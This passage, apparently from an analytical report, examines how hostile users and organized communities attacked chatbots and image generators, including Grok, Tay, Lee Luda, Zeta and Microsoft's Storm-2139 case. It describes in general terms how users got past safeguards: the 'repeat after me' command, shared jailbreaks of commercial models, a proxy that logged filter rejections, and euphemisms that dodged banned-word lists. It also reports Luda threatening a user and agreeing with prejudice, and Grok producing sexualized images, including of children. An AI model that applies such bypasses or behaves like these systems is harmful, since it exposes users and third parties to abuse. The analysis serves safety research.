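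On X, a user could get a sexualized image from Grok with one short reply to a photograph already in the conversation. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, argued that earlier tools had lacked Grok's distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform. Ahmed is a campaigner whose organization Musk has sued, but the figures support his argument. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the lower estimate, Grok was posting about 200,000 sexualized images a day. The comparison is rough, because a video takes more work to make than an image and many of Grok's images were much less explicit.

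The public reply also delivered the image to the person in it. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually reached only small audiences, but a reply under a woman's own photograph can still do damage by reaching her and the people who know her. On 5 January, one woman responded to a sexualized picture of herself by demanding that it be deleted immediately.

Public replies had existed since March, so they were not enough to cause the flood by themselves. The sudden publicity at the end of December probably mattered a great deal, because millions of people learned from it what to ask for, and each public result reminded others.

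Grok was no safer in private either. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10 percent by mid-January. But on Grok's own website and app, users could still make far more explicit images, including full nudity and sexual acts. Indicator reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

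Researchers could count the images on X because they were public, but they had no similar way to count those made in the app. When X restricted Grok, some users may have given up and others may have moved to the app. The fall on X therefore shows that fewer people had such images posted under their photographs, but not how many fewer images Grok was making.

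## Organized communities: how hostile users work together

An organized community is a group with a shared meeting place where members set targets, share methods and display results. Some of the people who attacked Tay met on a message board and posted instructions there. Most of the people who asked Grok to undress women around New Year probably did not belong to any group. They had seen Musk's picture, or a stranger's request, and tried the same thing.

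### Four kinds of coordination

People use the phrase "coordinated attack" for at least four different things, and each would leave different evidence.

| What is going on | How people come to act alike | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate individuals | Many people have the same idea independently | Attempts begin at scattered times and use different wording |
| Imitation | People see a result and try to get it too | Attempts follow a widely seen reply and copy the request that produced it |
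| Open sharing of methods | Someone publishes instructions and others follow them | The instructions appear before the surge, and attempts repeat their exact wording |
| Planned division of labor | People take on different tasks that depend on one another | Private messages, payments, shared tools, and work that stops when one person leaves |

Microsoft called the attack on Tay coordinated, which fits every category in the table except separate individuals. The public evidence suggests a mixture of imitation and shared methods. Soon afterward, users began asking Rinna about Hitler, which looks like imitation because the questions started when the news about Tay reached Japan.

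Outsiders often can't tell a coordinated attack from many users acting independently. *You Know What to Do* (2018), a study of attacks on YouTube videos, notes that anyone can see a sudden increase in hateful comments but not whether the comments are coordinated. A chatbot's developer has better information because it can read the conversations. If 500 accounts send the same odd sentence within an hour, including a spelling mistake from a message board post, the board is almost certainly the source. Accounts that raise the same subject in different words may be unconnected.

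The distinction affects what a developer should do. Deleting an offensive reply quickly will slow imitation, but it won't do much to stop a board whose members have already saved the instructions. If everyone depends on tools that a few people make, stopping those few may be enough, at least for a while.

### Why a small community can be a large threat

Once one member of a community finds a chatbot's weakness, the others can use it. Members can also learn from one another's failures. A hundred people who read one another's reports can skip the ten obvious ideas that a thousand people working separately might all try, and test new ones instead.

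Showing off results encourages further attempts. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (Hine, Onaolapo and colleagues, 2016) describes threads on /pol/ that filled with screenshots of a target's reaction and with fake accounts for members to use. It also reports that 57 percent of posts on /pol/ never received a direct reply, so a screenshot that drew a dozen replies was probably a success for whoever posted it.

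The board's design also moves users quickly from one thread to the next. Starting a new thread on 4chan pushes out the one that has gone longest without a post. On /pol/, new posts stopped protecting a thread from removal after it reached about 300 posts. If the same limit applied in March 2016, the thread about Tay, which had 315 replies, may have ended because of the limit and not because people had lost interest. Threads that reached the limit later that year had a median of 134 different posters, so the replies about Tay probably came from far fewer than 315 people.

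Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a report on people who build harmful chatbots, found that members of a board that deletes its threads preserved their tips on other websites. Newcomers could then learn from discoveries made in threads that no longer existed.

### How researchers detected raids on YouTube

A raid is an attempt by members of one online community to disrupt another. Hine's team wanted to know how often /pol/ users raided other communities. They collected about 8.3 million posts from /pol/ between 30 June and 12 September 2016, starting three months after Tay's release. In a typical raid, someone posted a link to a YouTube video or a Twitter hashtag with the words "you know what to do", and others began harassing the target.

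4chan banned users who explicitly called for raids, so searching for such calls would have missed many raids. The researchers examined the comments on 19,568 YouTube videos that users had linked to in 10,809 /pol/ threads. To compare threads of different lengths, they rescaled time for each video so that 0 was when someone posted the link and 1 was the last post in the thread. For 14 percent of the videos, commenting peaked between 0 and 1, while the thread was active.

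Comments peaked during the thread's lifetime on about 2,700 videos, or 14 percent, but these videos were not necessarily all raided. The researchers looked at comments from 10 thread lifetimes before the link to 10 after it. If the peaks had fallen at random in that period, about 5 percent would have fallen within the thread's lifetime, so 14 percent is nearly three times what chance would produce. But people often link to new videos, which tend to get most of their comments early, and this could explain part of the excess.

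The researchers therefore also tested whether activity in the two places rose and fell together. They calculated the time between each /pol/ post and each YouTube comment. After some smoothing, they took the most common gap as the lag. If people were commenting on the video and reporting back to the thread at the same time, the lag should be close to zero.

Videos with a lag near zero received more comments containing words from a dictionary of hate speech. Videos with a higher share of such comments during the thread than before it were also more closely synchronized with the thread, and the difference was statistically significant. Videos that shared many commenters with another video tended to be highly synchronized, which suggests that the same accounts took part in several raids.

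Hine and colleagues concluded that almost all the videos that received hateful comments during a thread's lifetime were probably connected to raids. This goes further than their evidence allows. A news report about a crime could attract racist comments on YouTube and a thread on /pol/ at the same time without either causing the other. The shared accounts make raids a more likely explanation, but people with similar views also watch similar videos. The researchers acknowledge that a dictionary of hateful words does not account for context and that their method cannot classify raids. They have good evidence that raids took place, but not a reliable count of them.

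### A raid on a machine-learning system that failed

The same researchers followed "Operation Google", a campaign launched in a public thread on /pol/ on 22 September 2016, six months after Tay. The thread called on people to replace racial slurs with the names of companies such as Google and Skype. The aim was to corrupt software that Google had announced for detecting abuse, another machine-learning system that /pol/ users hoped to spoil by changing its input.

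On /pol/, the word "google" appeared that day at more than five times its usual rate, but the burst was over by 26 September. The campaign hardly reached Twitter. On its busiest day there, its most popular hashtag appeared in 5 of the 3 million tweets in the researchers' sample. The sample covered 1 percent of public tweets, which implies roughly 500 tweets in all.

Operation Google had a clear target, a simple method and news coverage, but it failed to spread. Users on /pol/ could not see whether it had made a hidden abuse detector slightly worse. Tay was probably a more attractive target because it replied within seconds, so someone who tried the "repeat after me" command could see whether it had worked and had something to post on the board.

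/pol/ also had members outside the United States, despite its focus on American politics. Americans started the most threads, but users in New Zealand, Canada, Ireland, Finland and Australia started more relative to each country's number of internet users. These figures are based on the location of each user's internet connection, which users can disguise. Even so, a company that releases a chatbot for young Americans should expect some hostile users to live elsewhere.

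### Tracing raids to their source

In *TUBERAIDER*, Saeed, Papadamou and colleagues (2023) tried to work out which community a raid had come from. They collected more than 1.1 million YouTube videos linked from /pol/, a Reddit forum for Donald Trump supporters, and 16 Reddit forums about "incels", people who describe themselves as unable to find a partner. Their program looked for a surge in comments after the link appeared, then compared the comments' wording with each community's slang.

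In early tests, wording alone identified the source of 85 percent of the videos from the incel forums but only 25 percent of those from /pol/. The /pol/ result was worse than guessing, which would be right about one time in three. Accuracy for /pol/ rose to 71 percent when the researchers also considered the number of comments and how closely their timing matched the thread. The finished system was right more than 75 percent of the time and identified about 700 videos that had probably been targets of coordinated attacks.

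In those early tests, the correct answer was the community where the link had appeared. A high score therefore shows that the commenters sounded like that community and arrived at the right time, but it doesn't prove that anyone had planned an attack. The data end in 2019, and Reddit has since banned the Trump forum, so both studies are best read as a history of how hostile communities behaved in the years around Tay. They also measured comments on videos, and attacking a chatbot may appeal differently because it answers back.

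### Communities that build harmful chatbots

More recent communities attack other people's chatbots and also create their own. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, examined five services as they stood at the end of January 2025. Users of these services can create chatbots with personas and share them. The people making sexual chatbots met on 4chan's technology board, in special-interest forums on Reddit and on the chat service Discord. Many had found ways around the safeguards on language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and relied on those models for their chatbots.

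Graphika found more than 10,000 chatbots presented as sexualized minors or offering role-play involving them. Nearly all were on Chub AI, one of the five services covered, so the total mostly reflects that service. Graphika counted only chatbots it could find by searching for telltale words, so the true number may be higher.

These are counts of chatbots, and one enthusiast can make dozens. Graphika does not estimate how many people belong to the communities. Members are probably a small share of the users of such services, since Character.AI alone has more than 20 million monthly users (Lee and Joseph, *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on character.AI*).

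The communities routinely shared their discoveries. Since 2021, 4chan users had held weekly competitions to make chatbots on a given theme, some of which involved minors. Users saved conversations and posted them as demonstrations or trophies. Skilled members took requests from people who could not build a chatbot themselves. When a company released a new language model, members tested it and added it to a public ranking of how well each model handled role-play, including sexual role-play. A new model could therefore draw experienced hostile users as soon as it came out, regardless of its predecessor's safety record.

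Some members on Reddit thought that sexualizing minors went too far, while contributors to the 4chan board showed little concern about it. But the two groups exchanged many of the same techniques, so someone who shared a method for generating erotic fiction about adults could also be helping people who wanted sexual content about minors.

Racist and violent extremist chatbots were rare. None of the five services had more than 50 of them, out of tens or hundreds of thousands of chatbots, and most seemed to be made by individuals. This is surprising because Tay's attackers mainly wanted it to say racist things. Perhaps much of their enjoyment in 2016 came from embarrassing Microsoft, and building a chatbot to be racist doesn't embarrass anyone in the same way.

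Graphika also describes people with eating disorders who used chatbots as "coaches" that urged them not to eat. Their communities on X and Tumblr long predate modern language models. These users count as hostile here because they deliberately sought harmful replies, even though they had no quarrel with the companies.

Tay's attackers wanted publicity, but users like these have a good reason to avoid it, because a scandal might lead a company to tighten its filters. A developer that judges safety by the absence of scandals could therefore miss an organized community that uses its chatbot every day.

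### The network Microsoft calls Storm-2139

The clearest case of planned division of labor comes from a lawsuit. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three groups within a network the company calls Storm-2139. Creators made tools for getting around safeguards. Providers adapted and supplied these tools, often for money. Users then made images with the tools, many of them sexual images of celebrities.

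Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole paying customers' access codes and used their own server to pass users' requests to Microsoft's AI service. Users did not need to write any code. The defendants' software reported when Microsoft's filter rejected a request, and their server recorded the filter's results. A system like this can collect users' failures automatically, whereas people on a message board have to report them to one another.

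The complaint claims that most of this activity took place between July and September 2024 and that it produced thousands of harmful images. It names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and describes others in Austria, Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark. Microsoft had also identified two members in the United States. In all, the complaint describes only about a dozen people.

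The number of users may have been much larger. One email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single server had more than 3,500 users. That figure deserves little weight, because Microsoft published the email without confirming the number, and several such emails came from suspected members who were trying to blame one another.

Three of the seven users in the complaint apparently hadn't made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. They may only have wanted free access to an expensive service. A network built for abuse can attract people who don't intend to make anything harmful, and their payments or participation may help keep it running.

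All of this is Microsoft's side of the case. Its later summary, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, reports that a court let the company seize the network's websites but mentions no judgment against the members. The main target was an image generator, not a chatbot. The case is better evidence of how far hostile users can divide up their work than of how often they do so.

After the seizure, members speculated about who the defendants were and turned on one another. Microsoft saw the quarrels as a sign that legal action deters such groups. The action may well have frightened some members, but others responded by posting the names, photographs and personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

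### Whether China lacked such communities

XiaoIce's safe record would be easier to explain if it had never faced anything like /pol/. Hine and colleagues found that almost all posts on /pol/ were in English, and XiaoIce's users in China wrote to it in Chinese, so the board itself posed little danger to XiaoIce.

China also had large online crowds. In January 2016, two months before Tay's launch, users of the Chinese forum Di Ba flooded the Facebook page of Taiwan's president-elect, Tsai Ing-wen, with comments opposing Taiwanese independence. China blocks Facebook, so they had to get around the block. A group able to organize this could certainly have sent XiaoIce thousands of racist questions.

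They may still have lacked an easy method, since it is unclear whether XiaoIce had anything like Tay's "repeat after me" command. Without one, they would have had to get past XiaoIce's filters by trial and error, and would have had less to share with each other.

Hostile users could have targeted XiaoIce, since its replies on Weibo were public. Some people shared screenshots of its political answers in 2017, but they could have been acting separately or imitating others, so the screenshots don't show that a forum had organized a campaign.

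Groups like Di Ba probably lacked a motive to attack XiaoIce, but this is conjecture. Di Ba's users attacked a politician they saw as an enemy of their country. XiaoIce mostly avoided politics, and many people were fond of it, so a patriotic crowd had little reason to punish it. People who wanted to make it insult the Communist Party may have been willing to ask it a question or two, but organizing hundreds of others to do the same would have been much more dangerous.

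Organized attacks on XiaoIce may also have taken place and failed, or censors may have deleted the evidence. XiaoIce's developers did not report how many people tried to provoke it, and the studies of raids covered communities that wrote mainly in English. The lack of a known campaign against XiaoIce is therefore only weak evidence that nobody tried one.

According to Microsoft, by 2024 Storm-2139 included a toolmaker in Hong Kong and a user in mainland China. Their involvement is some evidence against the idea that such organized misuse is foreign to China, though two people cannot show what Chinese communities were like eight years earlier.

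If XiaoIce was safe because its users had no motive to attack it, it could have lost that protection as quickly as Rinna did when Rinna's users heard about Tay. The same news led Charlie Custer to test XiaoIce, but apparently no large group followed his example.

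## Lee Luda: abuse the developer expected

Unlike Microsoft, which did not foresee the attack on Tay, Scatter Lab's chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said he had expected people to abuse Luda. His company still had to take the chatbot offline after 20 days. He was right about the abuse, but he did not predict everything that went wrong.

The complaints became public over four days in January 2021. By Friday the 8th, message boards were full of posts about sexual conversations with Luda. The Korea Herald found titles such as "How to make Luda a sex slave", with screenshots. On the 9th, the entrepreneur Lee Jae-woong posted Luda's remarks about lesbians. On the 10th, Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection* that a campaign to suspend the service was growing because Scatter Lab had trained Luda on conversations from another of its products. Bu reported in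 *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* that by the 11th, users of that product suspected Luda of leaking their personal information. Scatter Lab announced the suspension that day, although some later accounts give the 12th.

Luda also insulted people other than lesbians. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics*, by Lee Hyo-jin in The Korea Times, reports that Luda called disabled people "wrong" and the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transportation "disgusting". Bu's headline, *Les Dislike" "Black People Are Gross" AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy*, quotes a similar remark about Black people.

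News reports often treated all this as one scandal, but it involved separate problems with different causes.

| Problem | Example | Did it take a hostile user? | Could a list of banned words stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of Luda | Users coax it into sexual talk and post the results | Yes | Only until users find other words |
| Harmful replies by Luda | It calls lesbians disgusting | No | Only if the message or reply contains a listed word |
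| Misuse of personal data | Scatter Lab builds it from private messages without valid consent | No | No |

Kim predicted that users would abuse Luda, but the forecast did not cover what Luda might say to someone who meant no harm, or whether the company had the right to use the messages.

### Conflicting figures for users and messages

Around the time of Luda's suspension, Pulse's *Korea’s controversial AI chatbot Luda to be shut down temporarily* (2021) reported 400,000 users, while The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) reported more than 750,000. Luda gained an average of at least 37,000 users a day, so Pulse may have used a count a week or so old. The higher figure is better supported, because several other outlets repeated it and Kim later gave a final total of 820,000.

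More than 80 percent of Luda's users were teenagers, according to Lee Hyo-jin. The privacy regulator found that 39,000 users, about 1 in 20, were children under 14 (Yonhap, *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach*, 2021). Some of the people who abused Luda were therefore probably minors.

Most outlets reported that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on 10 billion KakaoTalk messages, but Lee Hyo-jin's article gives 100 billion, which is almost certainly a mistake. Korean counts large numbers in units of 100 million, so 10 billion is "100" of these units, and a writer working in English could easily have turned that into 100 billion. The regulator's figure was 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people, or roughly 15,700 each. Couples who exchange 100 messages a day would reach that in about five months, but to reach 100 billion, everyone would have had to text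 at that rate for more than four years.

According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, Scatter Lab used the 9.4 billion messages to train Luda's algorithms, but Luda chose its replies from a separate database of 100 million messages written by women in their twenties.

### What Scatter Lab knew before the launch

Scatter Lab had two earlier apps, Text At and Science of Love. People submitted their KakaoTalk conversations, and Science of Love estimated how much affection the people in them had for each other. Scatter Lab could learn a lot from these apps about how couples write to each other, but they were poor evidence of how strangers would treat a fictional student. Kim said he had expected abuse because of the company's "service experience" but didn't name a product, so he may have meant a different one.

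In an August 2021 interview with Chea (2021), *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, Kim said that about 2,000 people had talked to Luda in a pilot lasting around six months before its release. The company picked biased and violent keywords out of their conversations and banned Luda from using them. He conceded that this was insufficient, because the words came from 2,000 people and 820,000 eventually used the chatbot.

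The difference in scale mattered because rare ideas seldom turn up in a small group. Suppose that only 1 person in 5,000 would think of a certain euphemism for getting Luda to talk about sex. There is about a 67 percent chance that none of 2,000 testers would try it, while about 164 of 820,000 users would. One of those users could then post it on a message board, where many others would learn it.

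The test probably had weaknesses besides its size. Kim did not give the testers' ages or say how the company had found them. If they were mostly adults, their conversations would not have reliably predicted how teenagers would talk to Luda. Even if they closely resembled the later users, they had much less reason to provoke Luda, because it was not yet famous and they had no large audience for the results.

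Jeon Chang-bae, who chaired the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, told The Korea Times that the developers should have run sufficient simulations and beta tests before opening Luda to the public. Scatter Lab had tested it for six months with 2,000 people chatting normally, which is longer than many companies would have. His criticism is still fair if "sufficient" refers to the kind of test. Fifty people paid to make Luda say hateful things might have found more problems in a week than those testers did in six months.

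### Why the forecast did not lead to adequate protection

A developer that expects abuse still has to predict what users will write in order to filter it. Scatter Lab banned some words it knew from its pilot, and users switched to others. The company kept adding to its list, but users could test a new phrase in seconds and share it immediately.

The company also planned to do much of the work after the launch. Kim wrote that it would use "hostile attacks as a material for training our AI" and apply the first results within the first quarter of 2021, which could have meant as late as the end of March, more than three months after the launch. He compared Luda to a person who needed time to learn how to behave. Expecting abuse seems to have made the company more willing to tolerate it for a while, though it could also have been a reason to delay the release or admit users gradually.

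Given what the company knew, a gradual release would have made sense. It could have expanded from 2,000 users to 20,000, checked what the new users were trying, and only then admitted more. This would have slowed Luda's growth and would not have guaranteed safety, but any filter failure would have affected fewer people.

Most importantly, the forecast was about users' behavior, and some of Luda's worst replies did not depend on abuse. Even a company that predicted every sexual message its chatbot would receive could miss such replies. Cho and colleagues reproduce a conversation in which a user asks Luda to say something on behalf of AI. Luda tells the user not to give it orders and threatens to cut the user's tongue off. The startled user asked others on the board whether Luda was always like this.

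### The difference from Tay

Kim had rejected the comparison with Tay because labelers would review Luda's conversations before it learned from them. Choi quotes him as suspecting that Tay failed because it "learned directly without intermediate steps". The evidence for that explanation is weak, since many of Tay's worst tweets came from a command to repeat what users wrote. But the precaution was still sensible, because one user's abuse does not change another user's replies as long as the labelers do their work well.

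Lee Hyo-jin reported that users described online how they had "trained" Luda to talk about sex. This need not contradict Kim. If a program takes the recent conversation into account, a patient user can steer it without permanently changing it, though anyone else would have to start from the beginning. Luda's users shared the method on message boards, so the abuse could spread without the chatbot learning anything.

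The precaution did nothing about harmful replies already in the data. If 1 in 10,000 of the 100 million messages in the reply database expressed contempt for some group, Luda had 10,000 such replies available on its first day. Namgung Hoon, the chief executive of Kakao Games, argued that Luda was not guilty of embodying the young generation's prejudices, according to Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). It makes more sense to blame Scatter Lab, which chose the messages and could have removed more of the offensive ones.

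Hateful messages are hard to remove because a message can be harmless where someone first wrote it and hateful elsewhere. A woman might have told her boyfriend that she really hated something and that it gave her goosebumps, meaning an insect. If the software picks that message when a user asks about lesbians, it becomes an insult to lesbians. Nobody has shown that Luda's notorious reply arose this way, and the original writer may well have meant it. Kim later made the same general point about labeling, citing "I don't like that person" as a sentence that becomes discriminatory only in certain contexts.

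Luda could also agree with a user's prejudice. In a conversation printed by Cho and colleagues, a user tells it to stop being a feminist, and it answers that it was just about to. When the user says that feminism sucks, it agrees, though it later calls the user's words "somewhat scary". Microsoft's Rinna had a similar weakness when people asked it about Hitler.

This agreeableness may have come from the training data. Partners who are fond of each other often humor each other, so software trained on their messages may tend to give agreeable replies. If so, this tendency made Luda both pleasant to talk to and easy to lead. Reviewing new conversations before training on them would not help, since users can already get the existing program to agree with them.

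### What users posted about Luda

The two studies by Cho and colleagues are the best evidence of what some of Luda's users were doing. Both use the same 639 screenshots from the "Lee Luda Gallery", a board on DC Inside, a Korean forum site similar to Reddit. The researchers left out duplicates, suspected fakes and posts with several screenshots. They chose the first eight days of January because a wave of trolls reached the board afterward. The sample therefore mostly describes the board before the scandal, and the proportion of hostile posts may have risen later.

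In the first study, three researchers read each screenshot along with the title its poster had given it, and judged whether the user was testing Luda and, if so, for what.

| Purpose | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 314 | 49.1% |
| Technical test, such as typos or repeated sentences | 114 | 17.8% |
| Drawing out its views on social issues | 72 | 11.3% |
| "Dating sim" or "taming", to make it submissive or sexually compliant | 64 | 10.0% |
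| Trying hate speech or sexual harassment on it | 54 | 8.5% |
| Looking for private information | 21 | 3.3% |

Excluding the technical tests, 211 posts (33 percent) showed someone testing Luda in a way that could produce a harmful reply. Judging by topic alone, the researchers counted only 150 conversations as hostile, so at least 61 posts showed this kind of testing without an openly hostile conversation. A filter that checks only the words in a chat would have trouble with such users, even with a perfect list of banned words.

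Some users also learned to manipulate Luda's other features. Luda kept an "intimacy level" that was supposed to rise as a user grew closer to it. One user repeatedly demanded a higher level and threatened to quit, and when the level went up by one, posted the exchange as a tip for others. This did little harm, but people shared methods for sexual conversations in the same way.

The second study compared how users behaved toward Luda with how they talked about it afterward. The researchers called users "double-faced" if they posted a warm conversation under a title that was mocking or otherwise at odds with it. In one example, a user comforts Luda and promises to stay with it, then posts the conversation under a title boasting of having had sex with it. The researchers put 104 posts, or 16 percent, in this category. Users seemed sincerely positive in 49 posts and sincerely negative in 82.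 The researchers could not judge sincerity in 342, and classed the remaining 62 as surprise at something Luda had said.

These numbers are less certain than those in the first study. The researchers' agreement on which posts were double-faced was only 0.45, compared with 0.60 on the purpose of testing, and they could not ask the users what they had meant. Even so, Scatter Lab could read the conversations, but the mockery was in the titles of posts on another website, so a developer that relied on its own chat logs would have counted some of these people as affectionate users.

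Other users were plainly sincere. One was moved when Luda comforted them at the end of a working day, and posted that they had never heard such words before. After the suspension, Scatter Lab received letters from people who missed Luda. One wrote that Luda had wished them a happy birthday when their parents had not. Kim said these letters were his reason for continuing. The company had an obvious interest in publicizing the letters, but they fit what Cho's team found on the board.

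### The dispute over the persona

Lee Jae-woong had called for an audit for discrimination before the service resumed, and had also objected that a woman of Luda's age was an easy target for harassment in Korea. Kim first answered that the company was considering both male and female chatbots and that the female one had simply been ready sooner. He also claimed that the chatbot's gender made no big difference to the abuse. Only this second claim directly contradicts Lee, and Kim gave no figures for it. Testing it would require releasing a male version to similar users, and Scatter Lab had released only the female one.

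By August, the company was answering a harsher charge, that misogynistic men in their thirties had designed an obedient young woman for people to harass. It replied that Luda's developers were women in their twenties and thirties who cared about women's rights, including the product manager, Choi Ye-ji. This is a good answer to the charge about motives, but it doesn't address Lee's objection about consequences, because a persona can attract harassment whatever its designers intended.

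The reply database contained messages from real women in their twenties, so a user who got a flirtatious reply out of Luda may have been reading something one of them had once written to her partner. Changing Luda into a middle-aged man would have required different messages as well as a new name and picture.

### The private messages and the fine

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated how Scatter Lab had used people's data, but not Luda's hateful remarks. Three days after the suspension, Chea (2021), in *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages*, found no report of anyone else investigating the remarks.

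On 28 April 2021, the commission found eight violations of the privacy law. Scatter Lab had relied on a clause in its apps' terms that mentioned "new service development", but the commission ruled that nobody could have understood from this that their private messages would go into a chatbot. The company had left names, phone numbers and addresses in the messages it used to train its algorithms. It had also posted 1,431 messages, containing 22 first names and 34 locations, on the code-sharing site GitHub, where they remained until January 2021.

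The penalty of 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, combined a surcharge of 55.5 million and a fine of 47.8 million. It came to about 172 won, or 15 cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages the company had used. It was the first time the South Korean government had penalized a company using AI technology for indiscriminate use of personal data.

It is harder to establish whether Luda revealed people's private details. Kim Bo-eun (2021) wrote in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that Luda had given out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers. Yonhap's report from the week of the suspension mentioned only claims that names and banks had come up in conversations. Kim Jong-yoon said the company had removed all letters and numbers from the database, and that 19 of about 20 disputed screenshots were doctored or obscured.

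If "letters" meant the Latin alphabet, this method would have removed account numbers and user IDs but left names and places written in Korean. That fits what the company admitted in January, that its filter had missed some names. Some names therefore probably leaked, but the claim about account numbers is more doubtful. Either way, the commission did not accept that the company had made the data anonymous. Shin & Kim note that the commission found a separate violation in the sharing of conversations from the reply database without pseudonyms.

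Users of the apps also brought a class action. A Seoul court ruled on it on 12 June 2025, and the case then went to appeal, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*. Scatter Lab lost the initial case but said its business would not suffer, according to an earlier headline listed in ZDNet Korea's *스캐터랩, 日서 '제타' 월 매출 11억 돌파…수익화 '기대'* (2026).

### Luda's return

Scatter Lab brought Luda back in stages in 2022. In August 2021, Kim had described plans that addressed several of the original faults. The company had erased the old databases and was asking Science of Love users for consent again. Three people would check each piece of data for discriminatory content, following a guideline based on government advice and AI ethics research. The company also planned to consult experts and run public beta tests.

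The largest change was that Luda would compose new sentences. Kim described the stored messages as only a hint, from which Luda would learn a sentence's structure before changing the content. This makes users less likely to receive a stranger's private message word for word, but Luda could still compose harmful replies, such as insults.

*Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) also describes an "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist" that Scatter Lab introduced in response to the scandal. A checklist can remind developers to ask who might be harmed, but its value depends on whether they are willing to delay a product when the answers are bad.

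### Zeta

In April 2024, Scatter Lab launched Zeta, an app in which people write stories with AI characters. Users can create the characters themselves, so the company no longer chooses every persona. A hostile user who once had to get Luda to break character can now design a character that behaves badly from the start.

About a year later, a reporter for the newspaper Asia Economy tried Zeta, which was open to anyone aged 14 or over. The resulting article, *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults*, describes characters that swore freely and a stalker character that installed a hidden camera in a men's locker room. When the reporter swore at a character in a rival service, Naver Webtoon, the character objected to the language. This was one person's trial, and crime is common in fiction, but it suggests that Scatter Lab had set looser limits than at least one competitor. Kim replied that the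 company would do its best to protect users through ethical principles and safeguards.

Zeta still succeeded commercially. The Korea Herald's *Zeta gains traction in Japan, eyes US expansion* reports 1.5 million monthly users in January 2026, more than 300,000 of them in Japan and over 90 percent in their teens and twenties. The company said it had succeeded in Japan without major localization, and it had begun a closed test in the United States. Scatter Lab was in something like Microsoft's position before Tay, with a product that had done well in one country and potential new users in another. The figures it published covered popularity, revenue and time spent in the app.

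In October 2026, Zeta got into trouble for producing sexual dialogue with characters presented as minors. Scatter Lab responded with plans to limit users aged 19 and under to three hours and 100,000 won in spending, the first per day and the second per month, and to block harmful conversations, according to Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026). In 2025 the average user spent a little over two hours a day in the app, so a three-hour limit would leave typical use unchanged. It also wouldn't change what characters say. The blocking system matters more, and its success will depend on whether it catches euphemisms better than Luda's list of banned words did.

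Time spent in the app may still affect safety. *'관계형 AI'에 빠져든 1020… 과몰입·유해 대화 노출 주의보* (Choi Hye-rim and Jang Min-kwon, 2026) linked longer use of relationship chatbots to harmful conversations and emotional dependence. Scatter Lab has a financial reason to encourage long use, since Kim said in January that an ad-funded app works only if people stay highly engaged.

On 17 November 2026, Edaily reported that Scatter Lab was setting up a safety team for Zeta, to be led by Kim. Almost six years earlier, Kim had said that abuse of Luda was fully to be expected.

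## What a safe record can show about new users

Microsoft and Scatter Lab both had to predict how new users would treat a chatbot from how other people had treated an earlier one. Surgeons and nuclear engineers face a similar problem when they want to know how much to trust an operation or a safety system that has worked every time so far. Their methods give a rough idea of how much a clean record shows about future safety, and how quickly it becomes less informative when the users change.

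### Four premises

Anyone who infers from a chatbot's safe record that it will be safe with new users must assume that the system is the same, people count harm in the same way, the new population has the same mix of users, and each kind of user behaves as before. If all four assumptions are true and the record is long enough, the new harm rate should be close to the old one.

| Premise | From XiaoIce to Tay |
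|---|---|
| The system is the same | False. Tay had new English material, a brasher manner and a "repeat after me" command that XiaoIce may have lacked |
| People count harm in the same way | Doubtful. XiaoIce's developers published no count of harmful replies, and Chinese censors and American reporters objected to different things |
| The mix of users is the same | Unknown, but probably false once /pol/ had found Tay |
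| Each kind of user behaves the same | False for hostile users, who soon had a published method that worked on Tay |

If XiaoIce had no "repeat after me" command, its users could not have tested one, and the first failure alone would have been enough to make its safe record a poor predictor of safety with new users.

A developer can check the first two premises before launch, because it knows what it changed in the software and how it counted harm. The other two are about people who have not used the chatbot yet. Microsoft could have listed every difference between XiaoIce's code and Tay's without learning what 4chan users would do.

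### How much a clean record can establish

Suppose a chatbot has had n conversations and none was harmful. If its true harm rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent, which is about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate much above 3 percent, but not one of 2 percent. For a chatbot with a million clean conversations, the bound is 3 harmful outputs per million.

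The bound applies only to the population that produced the record. It also depends on the conversations being independent, which they often are not. If a million conversations come from 10,000 people who each say much the same thing 100 times, they provide little more evidence than 10,000 conversations, and the bound is closer to 3 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that an assessor can include doubts about independence in the calculation and still get a cautious bound from failure-free tests. That helps with repetitive users, but the bound still applies only to the conditions of the tests.

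To apply a record to other users, a developer has to separate the kinds of user. The overall harm rate is the sum, over all kinds, of each kind's share of conversations multiplied by its own harm rate:

harm rate = (share of ordinary users × their rate) + (share of hostile users × their rate)

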